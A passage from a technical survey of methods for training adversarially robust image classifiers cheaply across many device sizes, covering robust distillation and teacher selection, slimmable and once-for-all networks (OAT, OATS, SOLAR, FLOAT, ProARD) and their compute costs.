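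The ResNet-50 trained 18 times faster with matching than with PGD training but lost more than 16 points of robust accuracy. Matching ran for 60 epochs and PGD training for 150, so each matching epoch was only about 7 times faster. A longer matching run or a stronger teacher than AlexNet might have recovered some of that accuracy.

### Robust datasets and shared encoders

An earlier method from Ilyas and colleagues puts the robustness into the training images. To build a new version of each image $x$, it takes a randomly chosen training image and changes it step by step until an adversarially trained network gives it and $x$ similar representations. The new image should then contain the features that the robust network uses and few of the fragile ones. Any number of students can train on the new dataset in the ordinary way, without attacks or a teacher.

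Converting the dataset works well for many targets because the developer does it only once, and each further student then takes no more compute than ordinary training. Vaishnavi and colleagues needed about six hours on a Titan V to convert CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using 1,000 steps per image. That is about as many operations as 87 epochs of PGD-10 training.

The students are hardly robust. At the limit used to train the original network, ResNet-50 students kept only 1.1% to 1.2% robust accuracy, compared with 48.5% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Another ResNet-50 trained on such a dataset reached 21.8% at half that limit, but only 2.3% at the full limit. Some fragile features evidently remain after the conversion, and a somewhat stronger attack can exploit them.

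Developers of vision-language models can also reuse a robust image encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model) unchanged. *Double Visual Defense* comes close to this by building Δ²LLaVA on ΔCLIP, whose adversarial training took far more compute. A second model built on the same encoder would not need to repeat that training. Reuse spreads the training compute over several services, but every product then has to run an encoder of the same size, which is too large for a small camera's memory.

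### Stronger teachers can produce weaker students

Zi and colleagues had already found that making a fixed teacher more robust helps the student only up to a point, an effect they call robust saturation. They explained it by the gap in capacity between a very large teacher and a small student.

Lee and Chung's 2025 paper tests this on a larger scale. They took 15 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six methods. The table shows the average AutoAttack accuracy of the six students for some of these teachers. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.5%.

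| Teacher | Weights (millions) | Teacher under AutoAttack | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.7% | 43.2% |
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 70.7% | 46.4% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.2% | 50.2% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.4% | 42.1% |
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.9% | 51.9% |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.5% | 45.4% |

The most robust teacher, Bartoldson and colleagues' record model, produced students more than three points worse than those trained without a teacher. The teacher that produced the best students was the second-weakest of the 15. Capacity can't explain the pattern, because Rebuffi's large network produced good students, Gowal's much smaller one produced poor ones, and Sehwag's has the same architecture as the student.

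The choice of teacher also mattered more than the choice of loss. Averaged over all 15 teachers, ARD students reached 45.2%, RSLAD students 47.6% and AdaAD students 49.1%. Within each method, students of the best and worst teachers differed by about ten points. ARD beat TRADES with only four of the 15 teachers, while AdaAD beat it with 12. AdaAD also beat RSLAD with every teacher, but by 1.5 points on average, a modest gain for so much extra teacher computation.

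### What goes wrong

Ineffective teachers are overconfident on the images that fool the student. Suppose an attack makes the student mistake a cat for a dog. A useful teacher might still classify the image as a cat, but with less confidence than before the attack. An ineffective teacher assigns almost all the probability to "cat", so its output adds little information to the label. The student then trains much as it would without a teacher and overfits in the same way.

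Lee and Chung measure this by asking whether the attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let $\delta_S$ be the change that an attack on the student finds and $\delta_T$ the change that an attack on the teacher finds. They call an image transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\Vert\,f_T(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\Vert\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

A training image is transferable if the teacher's output on the image perturbed to attack the student is at least as close to its output on the image perturbed to attack the teacher as to its output on the clean image. The share of transferable training images was 98% with Chen's teacher, 20% with Bartoldson's and 15% with Gowal's.

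To test whether confidence causes the damage or is only correlated with it, Lee and Chung took a teacher that worked well and mixed more and more of the correct label into its outputs. As the outputs became more confident, the predictions of students trained on different halves of the data differed more under attack, which is a sign of overfitting.

They also propose a remedy, SAAD, which gives each training image a weight that grows with the teacher's uncertainty about the attacked version. With Bartoldson's model as the teacher, a ResNet-18 student reached 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method and 46.5% for TRADES. SAAD also averages the student's weights during training, which can itself reduce overfitting, so the new weighting may not account for all of the gain. Switching to a better teacher, a wider version of Chen's network, helped more than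 switching to SAAD. With that teacher, the best earlier method reached 52.6% and SAAD reached 52.7%.

In 2026, Lee and Chung traced the problem to the training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly, of which there are thousands in CIFAR-10. A simple case shows the mechanism. With two classes, let $p$ be the student's probability for the correct class of an attacked image and $q$ the teacher's. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct class is

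$$p - q$$

On an image that the student cannot classify, $p$ stays near 0.5. If the teacher's output $q$ is also about 0.5, the gradient is close to zero and the image barely changes the student. If $q$ is close to 1, the gradient is about −0.5 at every step, which keeps pushing the student to raise its score. It can only do this by memorising random details of that image, and an attacker can then exploit what it has memorised, even on other images.

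Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network designed so that it cannot use one of the teacher's features. That network is far simpler than a real classifier, so their experiments matter more. They built training sets from CIFAR-10 in which up to 20% of the images were too difficult for a ResNet-18 to learn robustly. As that share grew, students of a confident teacher and networks trained without a teacher did worse on attacked test images. Students of an uncertain teacher held steady even when the share reached 20%. They also never reached full accuracy on the training images, which suggests that they did avoid fitting the difficult ones.

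Another comparison tested five distillation methods, each with a confident teacher and an uncertain one. At the end of training, the uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.6% under AutoAttack and the confident teacher's averaged 40.7%. Much of this gap comes from training for too long. Under PGD-20 the final gap was 12.5 points, but the confident teacher's students had fallen 7.2 points from their peak, while the uncertain teacher's students had fallen 0.5. Stopping each student at its peak would cut the gap to about six points. Early stopping therefore partly makes up for a badly chosen teacher with little extra compute, and it also helps in adversarial training without a teacher.

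Results on harder datasets are less clear. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the 2025 paper reports 13.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES and 17.7% to 22.5% for the six earlier distillation methods. The teacher came from a family that had not helped on CIFAR-10, so even a poor choice of teacher may be better than none when the student has little robustness to begin with.

### The cost of choosing a teacher

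A developer can download a robust teacher for CIFAR-10 instead of training one, but finding out whether it suits the student takes more work. Lee and Chung's survey used 90 student runs, one for each pair of teacher and method.

In the earlier invented example, a student takes 20 GPU hours, so training 50 students from a downloaded teacher takes 1,000. Trying 15 teachers on one student size before training the rest would add 280 hours. Trying all 15 on every size would bring the total to 15,000 hours, far more than adversarial training without a teacher would take. One search for a teacher may be enough for similar students. In the 2025 experiments, the teachers of Bartoldson and Gowal failed with both ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, but this evidence covers only two architectures.

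Lee and Chung's 2026 paper offers a cheaper test:

1. Train one network with ordinary PGD training and keep the copy with the highest robust accuracy.
2. Collect the training images that this network still gets wrong under attack.
3. Attack each candidate teacher on these images with PGD-10 and measure the entropy of its answers, which is high when it spreads its probability over many classes.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average entropy.

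For a ResNet-18, the second step gives about 8,400 images. Attacking a teacher on them takes about 15% as much compute as one epoch of PGD-10 training for a network of the teacher's size. Nearly all the compute goes into the reference network, which takes about as much as one student. The set of difficult images depends on the architecture, so a fleet of networks with very different sizes may need more than one reference network.

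In their tests, entropy on these images correlated strongly with the robustness of the students, while the teacher's own robust accuracy correlated negatively with it. The uncertain teacher in the comparison above had an entropy of 1.88 and the confident one 0.06. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30, so the uncertain teacher was close to guessing on those images. A very weak teacher would also be uncertain, so the test makes sense only among models that are already robust.

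Choosing the teacher well can also reduce the compute for each student. Bartoldson's teacher has about eight times as many weights as Chen's WideResNet-34-10. If it also needs about eight times as many operations, an AdaAD run with it takes about eight times as much compute. In the 2025 experiments, that larger run would have produced a student with 44.7% robust accuracy, while the run with Chen's teacher produced one with 53.2%.

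## What is saved when one network holds several widths?

Robustness distillation still requires a full training run, including attacks, for every student. Weight sharing instead trains the students together. In its simplest form, only the width varies, so a phone might use half the channels of a network that a server uses in full. Sharing weights saves storage and lets a device switch between sizes, but it saves little training compute in the adversarial methods below because they attack every width separately. These methods save training compute mainly by covering several trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy in one run.

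### Slimmable networks

In *Slimmable Neural Networks* (2018), Yu, Yang and colleagues wanted one network that could run at several widths, so that each phone could use the widest version it could run fast enough. The same version of MobileNet took 24 milliseconds per image on a OnePlus 6 and 1,507 milliseconds on an ASUS ZenFone 2.

In a slimmable network, a narrower version uses the first channels of every layer. If a layer has 64 channels, the half-width version uses channels 1 to 32 and the quarter-width version uses channels 1 to 16, with the same weights. Channel 10 therefore has to work at every width, while channel 50 is used only at full width. For each batch of images, the training program runs each width in turn, adds up the gradients and updates the weights once.

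The first attempt failed in an odd way. Training went smoothly, but accuracy on ImageNet's test images was about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Yu and colleagues blamed batch normalisation, a standard layer that keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale. For each channel it computes

$$y' = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages that it stored during training. A channel that adds up 64 inputs at full width adds up only 32 at half width, so its values have a different mean and spread. One stored average then fits none of the widths, although nothing looks wrong during training.

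Yu and colleagues' solution, switchable batch normalisation, gives each width its own normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights, and shares everything else. A slimmable MobileNet v1 trained this way was more accurate than separately trained networks at all four widths, by 0.6 points at full width and 3.3 at quarter width. A slimmable MobileNetV2 was 0.6 to 1.3 points less accurate than its separately trained counterparts. The researchers suspect that the narrow versions learn from the wide ones through the shared weights, much as a student network learns from its teacher in distillation.

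They also tried to save compute by training a narrow MobileNetV2, freezing its weights, then adding channels and training only those. The wider network reached 61.0% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the same network trained on its own, so the widths seem to need training together.

Some newer networks avoid the normalisation problem. In *Slimmable ConvNeXt*, Haberer, Wilhelm and Landsiedel (2026) use a network with layer normalisation, which computes the mean and spread for each image from the active channels. It stores no averages, so all widths can share one set of normalisation layers. Their smallest model, which holds three widths, reached 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet at full width, compared with 82.1% for the original single-width network. They did not use adversarial training.

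### Robustness as an input

Adversarial training often mixes a loss on clean images, $L_c$, with a loss on attacked images, $L_a$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_c + \lambda\,L_a$$

A $\lambda$ of 0 gives ordinary training, and a $\lambda$ of 1 trains only on attacked images. The developer normally has to fix $\lambda$ in advance and train again to try another value. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (OAT; Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this retraining by making $\lambda$ an input to the network. For each training image, OAT draws a value from six options (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1). This value sets the weights in the image's loss and indicates which trade-off the network should make.

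In the second part, OAT turns $\lambda$ into a list of 128 numbers, and two small networks added after each normalisation layer convert the list into a multiplier and a shift for every channel. A larger $\lambda$ can therefore scale some channels up and others down. After training, the user can trade clean accuracy against robustness by changing $\lambda$, without changing the weights. On SVHN, one OAT network ranged from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy under PGD-7 to 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust. It also worked at values of $\lambda$ not used in training, such as 0.5 and 0.7.

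### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

OAT's first version performed much worse than networks trained for a single $\lambda$. On SVHN, its robust accuracy stayed near 62% for every $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, with clean accuracy below 94%. The network had learned to handle attacked images, but the $\lambda$ input that was supposed to control it had little effect.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the averages stored by batch normalisation. They trained a separate ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for each $\lambda$ and compared the networks' last normalisation layers. The averages for all the nonzero values largely overlapped, but those for $\lambda = 0$ were far from the rest, even from those for $\lambda = 0.1$. A single normalisation layer used for all values of $\lambda$ would have to store a compromise between the two groups.

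OAT therefore uses dual batch normalisation, with one layer for $\lambda = 0$ and another for all other values. The idea comes from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019), which proposes that clean and attacked images belong to two different domains and need separate statistics. OAT splits by $\lambda$ instead, so when $\lambda$ is 0.3, for example, both the clean and the attacked version of an image go through the second layer.

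OAT needs the split only because its settings include ordinary training ($\lambda = 0$). When Wang and colleagues left that setting out, a network with a single normalisation layer came within half a point of separately trained networks on CIFAR-10. But its best clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.1% for OAT with dual normalisation. A developer who never needs the least robust setting could do without the second layer.

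The reason dual normalisation helps is uncertain. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, argues that the gap between clean and attacked images is not very large, and that separate values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ matter more than separate statistics. For widths, the evidence suggests that separate statistics matter more. When Yu and colleagues kept separate statistics but shared $\gamma$ and $\beta$ across widths, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, whereas sharing the statistics as well had reduced it to chance.

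If Zhang is right, layer normalisation may not be a complete solution for adversarial training. It removes the stored statistics, but clean and attacked images would still share one $\gamma$ and one $\beta$. However, Xie and Yuille suggest batch-independent normalisation as an alternative to separate layers. The ConvNeXt experiments cannot settle the question because they involved no attacks.

### The OATS training loop

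OATS combines OAT with slimming, so the user can choose both $\lambda$ and the width. Wang and colleagues used widths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. They left out quarter width because its robust accuracy was too low to be useful. Each original normalisation layer becomes six, one for every combination of three widths and two kinds of setting. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and draw a $\lambda$ for each one.
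2. Switch to one of the widths and to its normalisation layers.
3. Attack that width's network with PGD-7 to produce a set of altered images.
4. Compute the loss on the clean and altered images, run a backward pass and keep the gradients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other two widths, adding up the gradients.
6. Update the shared weights once.

Step 3 takes the most compute. PGD follows the gradient of the network it is attacking, and the half-width network has a different gradient from the full one. An image altered to make one network misclassify it may also work on the other, but it is unlikely to be the worst case for both. OATS therefore makes three sets of altered images from each batch and discards them after one update.

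On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, OATS came very close to the PGD-ATS baseline, a slimmable network adversarially trained for one fixed $\lambda$. At a width of 0.75, the most robust OATS setting was 0.7 points higher in clean accuracy and 1.3 points higher in robust accuracy. Because both networks share weights across widths, this comparison tests whether one network can cover several values of $\lambda$ without loss, but not how sharing widths affects robustness.

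### Counting the compute

As explained earlier, halving the width of a convolutional network cuts its computation to roughly a quarter. Yu and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 agree well with this square rule. The full network needs 4.1 billion operations per image, the three-quarter version 2.3 billion and the half-width version 1.1 billion, or 56% and 27% of the full amount. The three widths in OATS therefore need

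$$0.5^2 + 0.75^2 + 1^2 = 0.25 + 0.56 + 1 = 1.81$$

times the compute of the full width alone. Three separate adversarial runs, one for each width, also need 1.81 times as much. Every width still gets its own attack, its own forward pass and its own backward pass in both cases. The only steps that the widths share are loading the batch and updating the weights, which take very little time when each update follows seven attack passes.

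OATS saves compute on the robustness settings. Training a separate network for each of six values of $\lambda$ takes six runs, while OAT covers all six values in one run, with the same number of epochs per run. All figures in the table are in units of full-width adversarial runs.

| What the developer wants | Separate runs | One shared run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One width, six values of λ | 6 | 1 | 6 times |
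| Three widths, one value of λ | 1.81 | 1.81 | None |
| Three widths, six values of λ | 10.9 | 1.81 | 6 times |

The factor of six slightly overstates the saving, because a separate run with $\lambda = 0$ needs no attack and a run with $\lambda = 1$ can skip the clean images. If an ordinary training step is 3 units, the six separate steps come to 100 units. An OAT step takes 20 units if every image is attacked, as in the pseudocode, so the saving is closer to a factor of five. The added layers also increase the network's operations by 1.7%. Wang and colleagues do not report training times to check these compute estimates against.

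The saving depends on how many values of $\lambda$ the developer would otherwise have trained separate networks for. A robot that should behave more cautiously in bad weather could use several, and so could a developer who doesn't yet know which trade-off suits the product. But a company that has already chosen one trade-off and only needs it on three kinds of device saves nothing by using OATS. Because OAT also works at values of $\lambda$ between the trained ones, one could claim a saving of any size by counting more of them.

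Sharing widths saves storage. With 8 bits per weight, a ResNet-34 takes up about 21 megabytes, and three separate networks at the OATS widths would take up about 39. The slimmable version needs only the 21 megabytes plus a few extra normalisation layers. OAT's added layers raise this to about 31 megabytes, but their output depends only on $\lambda$, so a developer who fixes $\lambda$ can compute it once and leave the layers out of the product.

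The storage saving matters most on a device that changes width while running. A phone that enters power-saving mode, for example, can drop to half width at once without downloading anything. A camera that always runs at half width saves no storage, because it needs only a quarter of the full network's weights whether they come from a shared network or a separate training run.

### Eight widths and separate output layers

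Adding more widths makes the shared run longer. Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAR*, train up to eight widths adversarially, from one-eighth to full width, using the same loop as OATS. By the square rule, this takes

$$\frac{1^2+2^2+\dots+8^2}{8^2} = \frac{204}{64} \approx 3.19$$

full-width runs, which is again what eight separate runs would take. In general, $K$ evenly spaced widths take

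$$\frac{(K+1)(2K+1)}{6K}$$

full-width runs, or roughly a third of $K$ when there are many. Fifty widths would take about 17. The earlier cost formula treated the one-off compute $F$ as fixed, but in this training loop $F$ grows with every width, so adding more targets never brings the developer to a break-even point. To keep $F$ fixed, a method has to train only some of the students on each batch, as Haberer and colleagues do by picking one width at random.

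The square rule is almost exact for the ResNet-34 in *SOLAR*, whose half-width version needs 291 million operations and whose eighth-width version needs 18.6 million, about a sixteenth as many. The rule is less accurate for MobileNetV2, whose eighth-width version needs a fifth as many operations as the half-width one. The narrow versions of a phone network therefore save less compute than expected from the rule, however the developer trains them.

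SOLAR gives each width of a slimmable network its own output layer to improve accuracy. Slimmable networks normally share this layer, but the narrowest and widest networks produce quite different features, and Tareen and colleagues argue that making them use the same output weights holds both back. For a ResNet-34 with eight widths, the separate layers add 0.08% to the number of weights, and each width needs as many operations as before. For a MobileNetV2 with 64 widths, they add 12% to the number of weights.

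The table shows the largest gains over OATS at any width, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Widths | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | WideResNet-16-8 | 8 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 8 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| STL-10 | WideResNet-40-2 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

These are best-case results. The smallest SVHN network, for example, gained 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 points of robust accuracy at its best settings, reaching 94.0% and 53.1%. The robust accuracy was measured with PGD-7, the same attack used in training. AutoAttack is stricter, so the SOLAR networks are probably less robust than they look. Both methods faced the same attack, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score.

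In ordinary training, the gains seem to last after fine-tuning. A MobileNetV2 at one-eighth width, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, reached 89.6% accuracy when it came from a network with separate output layers and 87.2% when it came from one with a shared output layer. This suggests that separate output layers improve the shared weights, and that fine-tuning each width afterwards can't provide the same benefit.

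### Measured training times

Counting operations may underestimate what sharing saves, because training also spends time on other work. In *Small-Footprint Slimmable Networks for Keyword Spotting*, Akhtar, Khursheed and colleagues (2023) timed slimmable networks that listen for a wake word, such as a voice assistant's. They trained the networks without attacks. The last column below shows the square rule's prediction for evenly spaced widths.

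| Widths | Seconds per step | Compared with one width | Square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 3.72 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

Forty widths took less than four times as long as one, and going from two widths to 40 added only about 0.06 seconds per width. This is probably because the networks are tiny, with fewer than 250,000 weights, so most of the time likely goes to preparing the batch and other fixed work that all the widths can share.

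Akhtar and colleagues say that sharing weights cuts the time per step by a factor of four when there are four widths. Their timings give a factor of about 2.5, since four separate steps would take at most 4.04 seconds and the shared step takes 1.63. The slimmable networks trained for 30 epochs instead of 20, which lowers the overall factor to about 1.7. For 40 widths, the factor is about 11 per step and 7 overall.

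Attacks would shrink these savings further, because they multiply the work done for each width but not the fixed work. As a rough estimate, PGD-7 would increase the time per width from 0.06 seconds to about 0.33. A step with 40 widths would then take nearly 15 seconds, and the overall saving would fall from 7 times to about 2.4 times. Larger image classifiers need much more GPU time per pass, so an even smaller share of their training time is fixed. The square rule is probably roughly accurate for the networks in OATS and SOLAR.

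### FLOAT

Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023), in *FLOAT*, set out to make OAT faster. They replace its added layers with random noise in the weights. Each layer's weights $\theta$ become

$$\theta + \lambda\,\alpha\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is noise with the same spread as the weights and $\alpha$ is a strength that the network learns. Training uses only two settings. Clean images go through the original weights, with $\lambda = 0$, and attacked images go through the noisy ones, with $\lambda = 1$. After training, the user can scale the noise up or down to get something in between. On CIFAR-10, a FLOAT ResNet-34 had 94.8% clean and 22.5% robust accuracy without noise, and 89.1% and 56.7% with full noise, again under PGD-7.

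FLOAT trained up to 1.43 times faster per epoch than OAT. Kundu and colleagues attribute this in one passage to FLOAT not having OAT's added layers, and in another to it not using intermediate values of $\lambda$. Neither can be the main cause, because plain PGD training, which has no added layers and uses only one value of $\lambda$, was also up to 1.37 times slower than FLOAT. If the two maximum figures come from the same network, OAT was only about 4% slower than plain PGD training.

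The pseudocode suggests a better explanation, which is that FLOAT splits each batch in half and attacks only one half. In the units used above, that takes an average of 10 units per image, compared with 20 for an OAT step, so training might be expected to run twice as fast. The measured speedup was smaller, perhaps because small batches often use a graphics processor less efficiently. The slimmable version of FLOAT came close to the expected speedup, training up to 1.9 times faster than slimmable OAT.

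Training on half as many attacked images did not appear to make FLOAT less robust. In the comparisons by Kundu and colleagues, it matched or beat OAT and plain PGD training. It also matched or beat plain PGD training when tested with a version of AutoAttack designed for networks with randomness. FLOAT's noise may be part of the reason, so the result doesn't show that any network can skip half its attacks. If halving the attacked images also works in ordinary adversarial training, a developer could do the same when training each width separately. The totals for shared and separate training would then fall by the same factor, and sharing the widths would still save no attack passes.

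## How does ProARD train one network and extract many robust students?

ProARD trains one large robust network and then trains smaller student networks inside it, so a developer can extract a student of the right size and use it without further training. For each batch, ProARD draws students at random and attacks only those, so its training compute does not depend on how many students the network contains. OATS and SOLAR attack every width on every batch, so their compute grows with the number of widths. Mousavi and colleagues presented ProARD at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in July 2025. Its training plan comes from Once-for-All, which Cai and colleagues developed for ordinary training.

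### Once-for-All training

The shared network of Cai and colleagues has five groups of layers and can shrink in three ways. Each group can use two, three or four layers. Each layer's kernel, the small grid of weights that a convolution slides over the image, can be 7, 5 or 3 pixels on a side. Each layer can also widen its input by a factor of three, four or six (the expansion ratio) before narrowing it again.

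The smaller versions reuse the weights of the larger ones:

- The centre of a 7 × 7 kernel serves as the 5 × 5 kernel, and the centre of that serves as the 3 × 3 kernel. The best central weights differ between sizes, so the network also learns two small matrices that convert them, at a cost of 706 extra weights per layer.
- A shallower group keeps its first layers and skips the last ones.
- A narrower layer keeps the channels whose weights have the largest total size.

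Cai and colleagues train the largest network first and then add smaller ones to the set they sample from, a method they call progressive shrinking. For each batch, the program samples one or more subnetworks, adds up their gradients and updates the shared weights once.

| What becomes adjustable | Epochs | Subnetworks per update |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, largest network only | 180 | 1 |
| Kernel size | 125 | 1 |
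| Depth, down to 3 layers and then 2 | 25 + 125 | 2 |
| Expansion ratio, down to 4 and then 3 | 25 + 125 | 4 |

Larger subnetworks can still be sampled throughout training, and the trained largest network acts as a teacher for the others. Cai and colleagues give two reasons for training from large to small. The large networks are already accurate when training the small ones begins to change the shared weights, and the small ones start with the most important weights of a trained network. In their ImageNet tests, a subnetwork with full depth but the smallest kernels and expansion ratio reached 74.8% accuracy with progressive shrinking and 71.5% without it.

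### ProARD's training stages

Mousavi and colleagues apply this plan to two networks, one based on ResNet-50 and one on MobileNetV3, and add attacks to every stage. ResNet-50 consists mostly of bottleneck blocks, which reduce their input to fewer channels, process it and then widen it again. In ProARD, "width" sets the number of channels that leave a block, and "expansion" sets the number in the middle as a share of the width. A block with 1,024 outgoing channels at full width has about 666 at a width of 0.65, and an expansion of 0.2 then leaves about 133 in the middle.

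The widths are 0.65, 0.8 and 1.0, and the expansions are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.35. Each group of layers also has three possible depths. The MobileNet version varies the kernel size instead of the width.

| Training stage | Epochs | What varies | Networks in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network, with TRADES | 300 | Nothing | 1 |
| First student stage | 120 | Width | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| Second student stage | 120 | Width and depth | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
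| Third student stage | 120 | Width, depth and expansion | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |

For each batch of 128 images in the student stages, the program draws one or more students from those the current stage allows. It attacks each student at 8/255 and updates it with RSLAD, the distillation method of Zi and colleagues, using the largest network as the teacher. Mousavi and colleagues say other distillation losses would work, but they tested only RSLAD. Each student's weights are part of the shared network, so updating one student changes every other student that uses the same weights.

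It is unclear whether the teacher stays fixed while the students train. The largest network is both the teacher and part of the shared network, so training the students should also change the teacher's outputs. Mousavi and colleagues' paper describes only one network, the "dynamic teacher", but their released code trains the teacher in a separate first step, which suggests that a frozen copy guides the students. If so, the shared network's largest version can diverge from that copy and may become more or less robust than it.

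Like Once-for-All, the code also splits the second and third student stages into two phases each, so the smallest depths and expansions probably enter training last.

### Why the number of students does not affect the cost

The count of students works as follows. With three widths and three expansions, each layer has nine versions. A group with two layers then has 9² versions, a group with three has 9³ and a group with four has 9⁴. That makes 7,371 versions of each group, and for five groups

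$$\left(9^2+9^3+9^4\right)^5 = 7371^5 \approx 2\times10^{19}$$

Cai and colleagues use the same formula for their own network, with kernel sizes in place of widths. The formula probably overstates the number of students for a ResNet. A plain shortcut adds a block's input to its output, so the two need the same number of channels, and all the blocks in a group would have to share one width. That would leave $3\,(3^2+3^3+3^4) = 351$ versions of each group and about 5 × 10¹² students, which is still far more than any developer could use.

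The goal of training is a low average loss over all these students:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(w_s,x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of students, $w$ stands for the shared weights and $w_s$ for the part of them that student $s$ uses. Computing the exact gradient would mean attacking every student on every batch. But if the program draws one student at random, with each equally likely, that student's gradient equals the exact one on average. It is only noisier. For $U$ updates with $m$ students each, the compute is

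$$U\,m\,\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average compute needed to attack and update one student. The number of students doesn't appear in the formula. Adding a fourth width would raise the count enormously and leave the training compute about the same, as long as the average size of a student stays the same and the developer doesn't lengthen the schedule.

The drawback is that the student a developer extracts has almost certainly never been trained as a whole network. On CIFAR-10, 360 epochs with batches of 128 come to about 141,000 updates. With one student per update, training reaches at most one in 150 trillion of the 2 × 10¹⁹ students. Mousavi and colleagues do not say how many students they draw per update, but even four would change this fraction little.

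The parts of an extracted student have been trained, even if that exact combination has not. In the third student stage, each of a layer's nine versions comes up about 5,200 times if the layer is always present. The method therefore assumes that layers trained in many different combinations will also work together in a new one. Experiments are needed to show whether this holds for robustness, because a small mismatch between two layers might barely affect accuracy on clean images but still give an attacker something to exploit.

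### Random and progressive sampling

On CIFAR-10, Mousavi and colleagues tried the alternative of drawing from all 2 × 10¹⁹ students from the start, again with the largest network, trained with TRADES, as the teacher. Most of the students did much worse than a ResNet-50 trained separately with TRADES. The most accurate of 2,000 students was 13.3 points behind the ResNet-50 in clean accuracy and apparently 12.6 points behind in robust accuracy.

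The paper then compared 1,000 students from each kind of training. With ResNet, progressive training raised the highest accuracy among the students by 13 points over random sampling, and the highest robustness by 14 points. With MobileNet, the gains were 10 and 5 points. Progressive training therefore recovers roughly the accuracy and robustness lost under random sampling.

Random sampling fails because the students interfere with each other. A channel in the middle of a block may be one of 133 in one student and one of 358 in another, and its best weights differ between the two. When all sizes train together from the start, each update can undo part of an earlier one. Progressive training changes one kind of setting at a time, so a newly added student differs from well-trained ones in fewer ways.

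Interference seems to do more damage in adversarial training than in standard training. Progressive shrinking added three to four points in Cai and colleagues' work, compared with 13 on the ResNet here. The datasets and networks also differ, so the attacks may not explain the larger gain. Mousavi and colleagues do not report how many epochs the random run had. If it had fewer than 360, part of the 13-point gain would come from longer training.

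It is also unclear whether large to small is the best training order. *GrowTAS* (2025), a method for vision transformers, starts with small subnetworks and moves to large ones. Its experiments found that the internal features of a well-trained subnetwork were quite different from those of smaller ones cut out of it, which counts against the idea that small students inherit a good starting point. When the small subnetworks train first, they face little interference, and a later step can improve the large ones without changing the weights that the small ones use. This order could suit phones and cameras, where the small students matter most. But the developer would have to train a large robust network separately to use one as the teacher from the start.

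One ProARD student with full depth and expansion but only 0.65 times the full width was nearly as accurate and robust as the largest network. By the square rule from the previous section, it should need about 42% as many operations.

### Choosing a student for one target

A developer with a new camera has to find one suitable student among 2 × 10¹⁹. Suppose the camera can run 2,000 million operations per image. (Mousavi and colleagues set a limit of 2,000 in their search, presumably in millions.) The selection takes five steps, and the developer needs to do the first two only once for the whole fleet.

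1. Draw 2,000 students from the finished network and measure the clean accuracy of each and its robust accuracy under PGD-20.
2. Describe each student by a list of its widths, depths and expansions, and train a small network to predict the two accuracies from the list. This predictor trains for 30 epochs.
3. Generate a random population of students and score them with the predictor, keeping to the camera's limit.
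4. Improve the population over 100 generations with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with more than one goal.
5. Extract the chosen student and test it directly.

In each generation, NSGA-II compares students on both clean and robust accuracy, combines and slightly alters the better ones, and discards the worse ones. For example, if student A has 86% clean and 53% robust accuracy, student B has 85% and 54%, and student C has 85% and 52%, then A beats C on both measures and C is discarded first. A has higher clean accuracy than B but lower robust accuracy, so both stay. Among students of equal rank, the algorithm gives priority to those least like the others in accuracy and robustness, which keeps a range of trade-offs available. The developer still has to choose between students such as A and B.

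The predictor's root-mean-square error on 300 students outside its training set was 0.0072 for robust accuracy and 0.0076 for clean accuracy (the abstract gives 0.0073), or about three-quarters of a percentage point. Cai and colleagues' predictor had an error of 0.21 points, but they trained it on 16,000 subnetworks.

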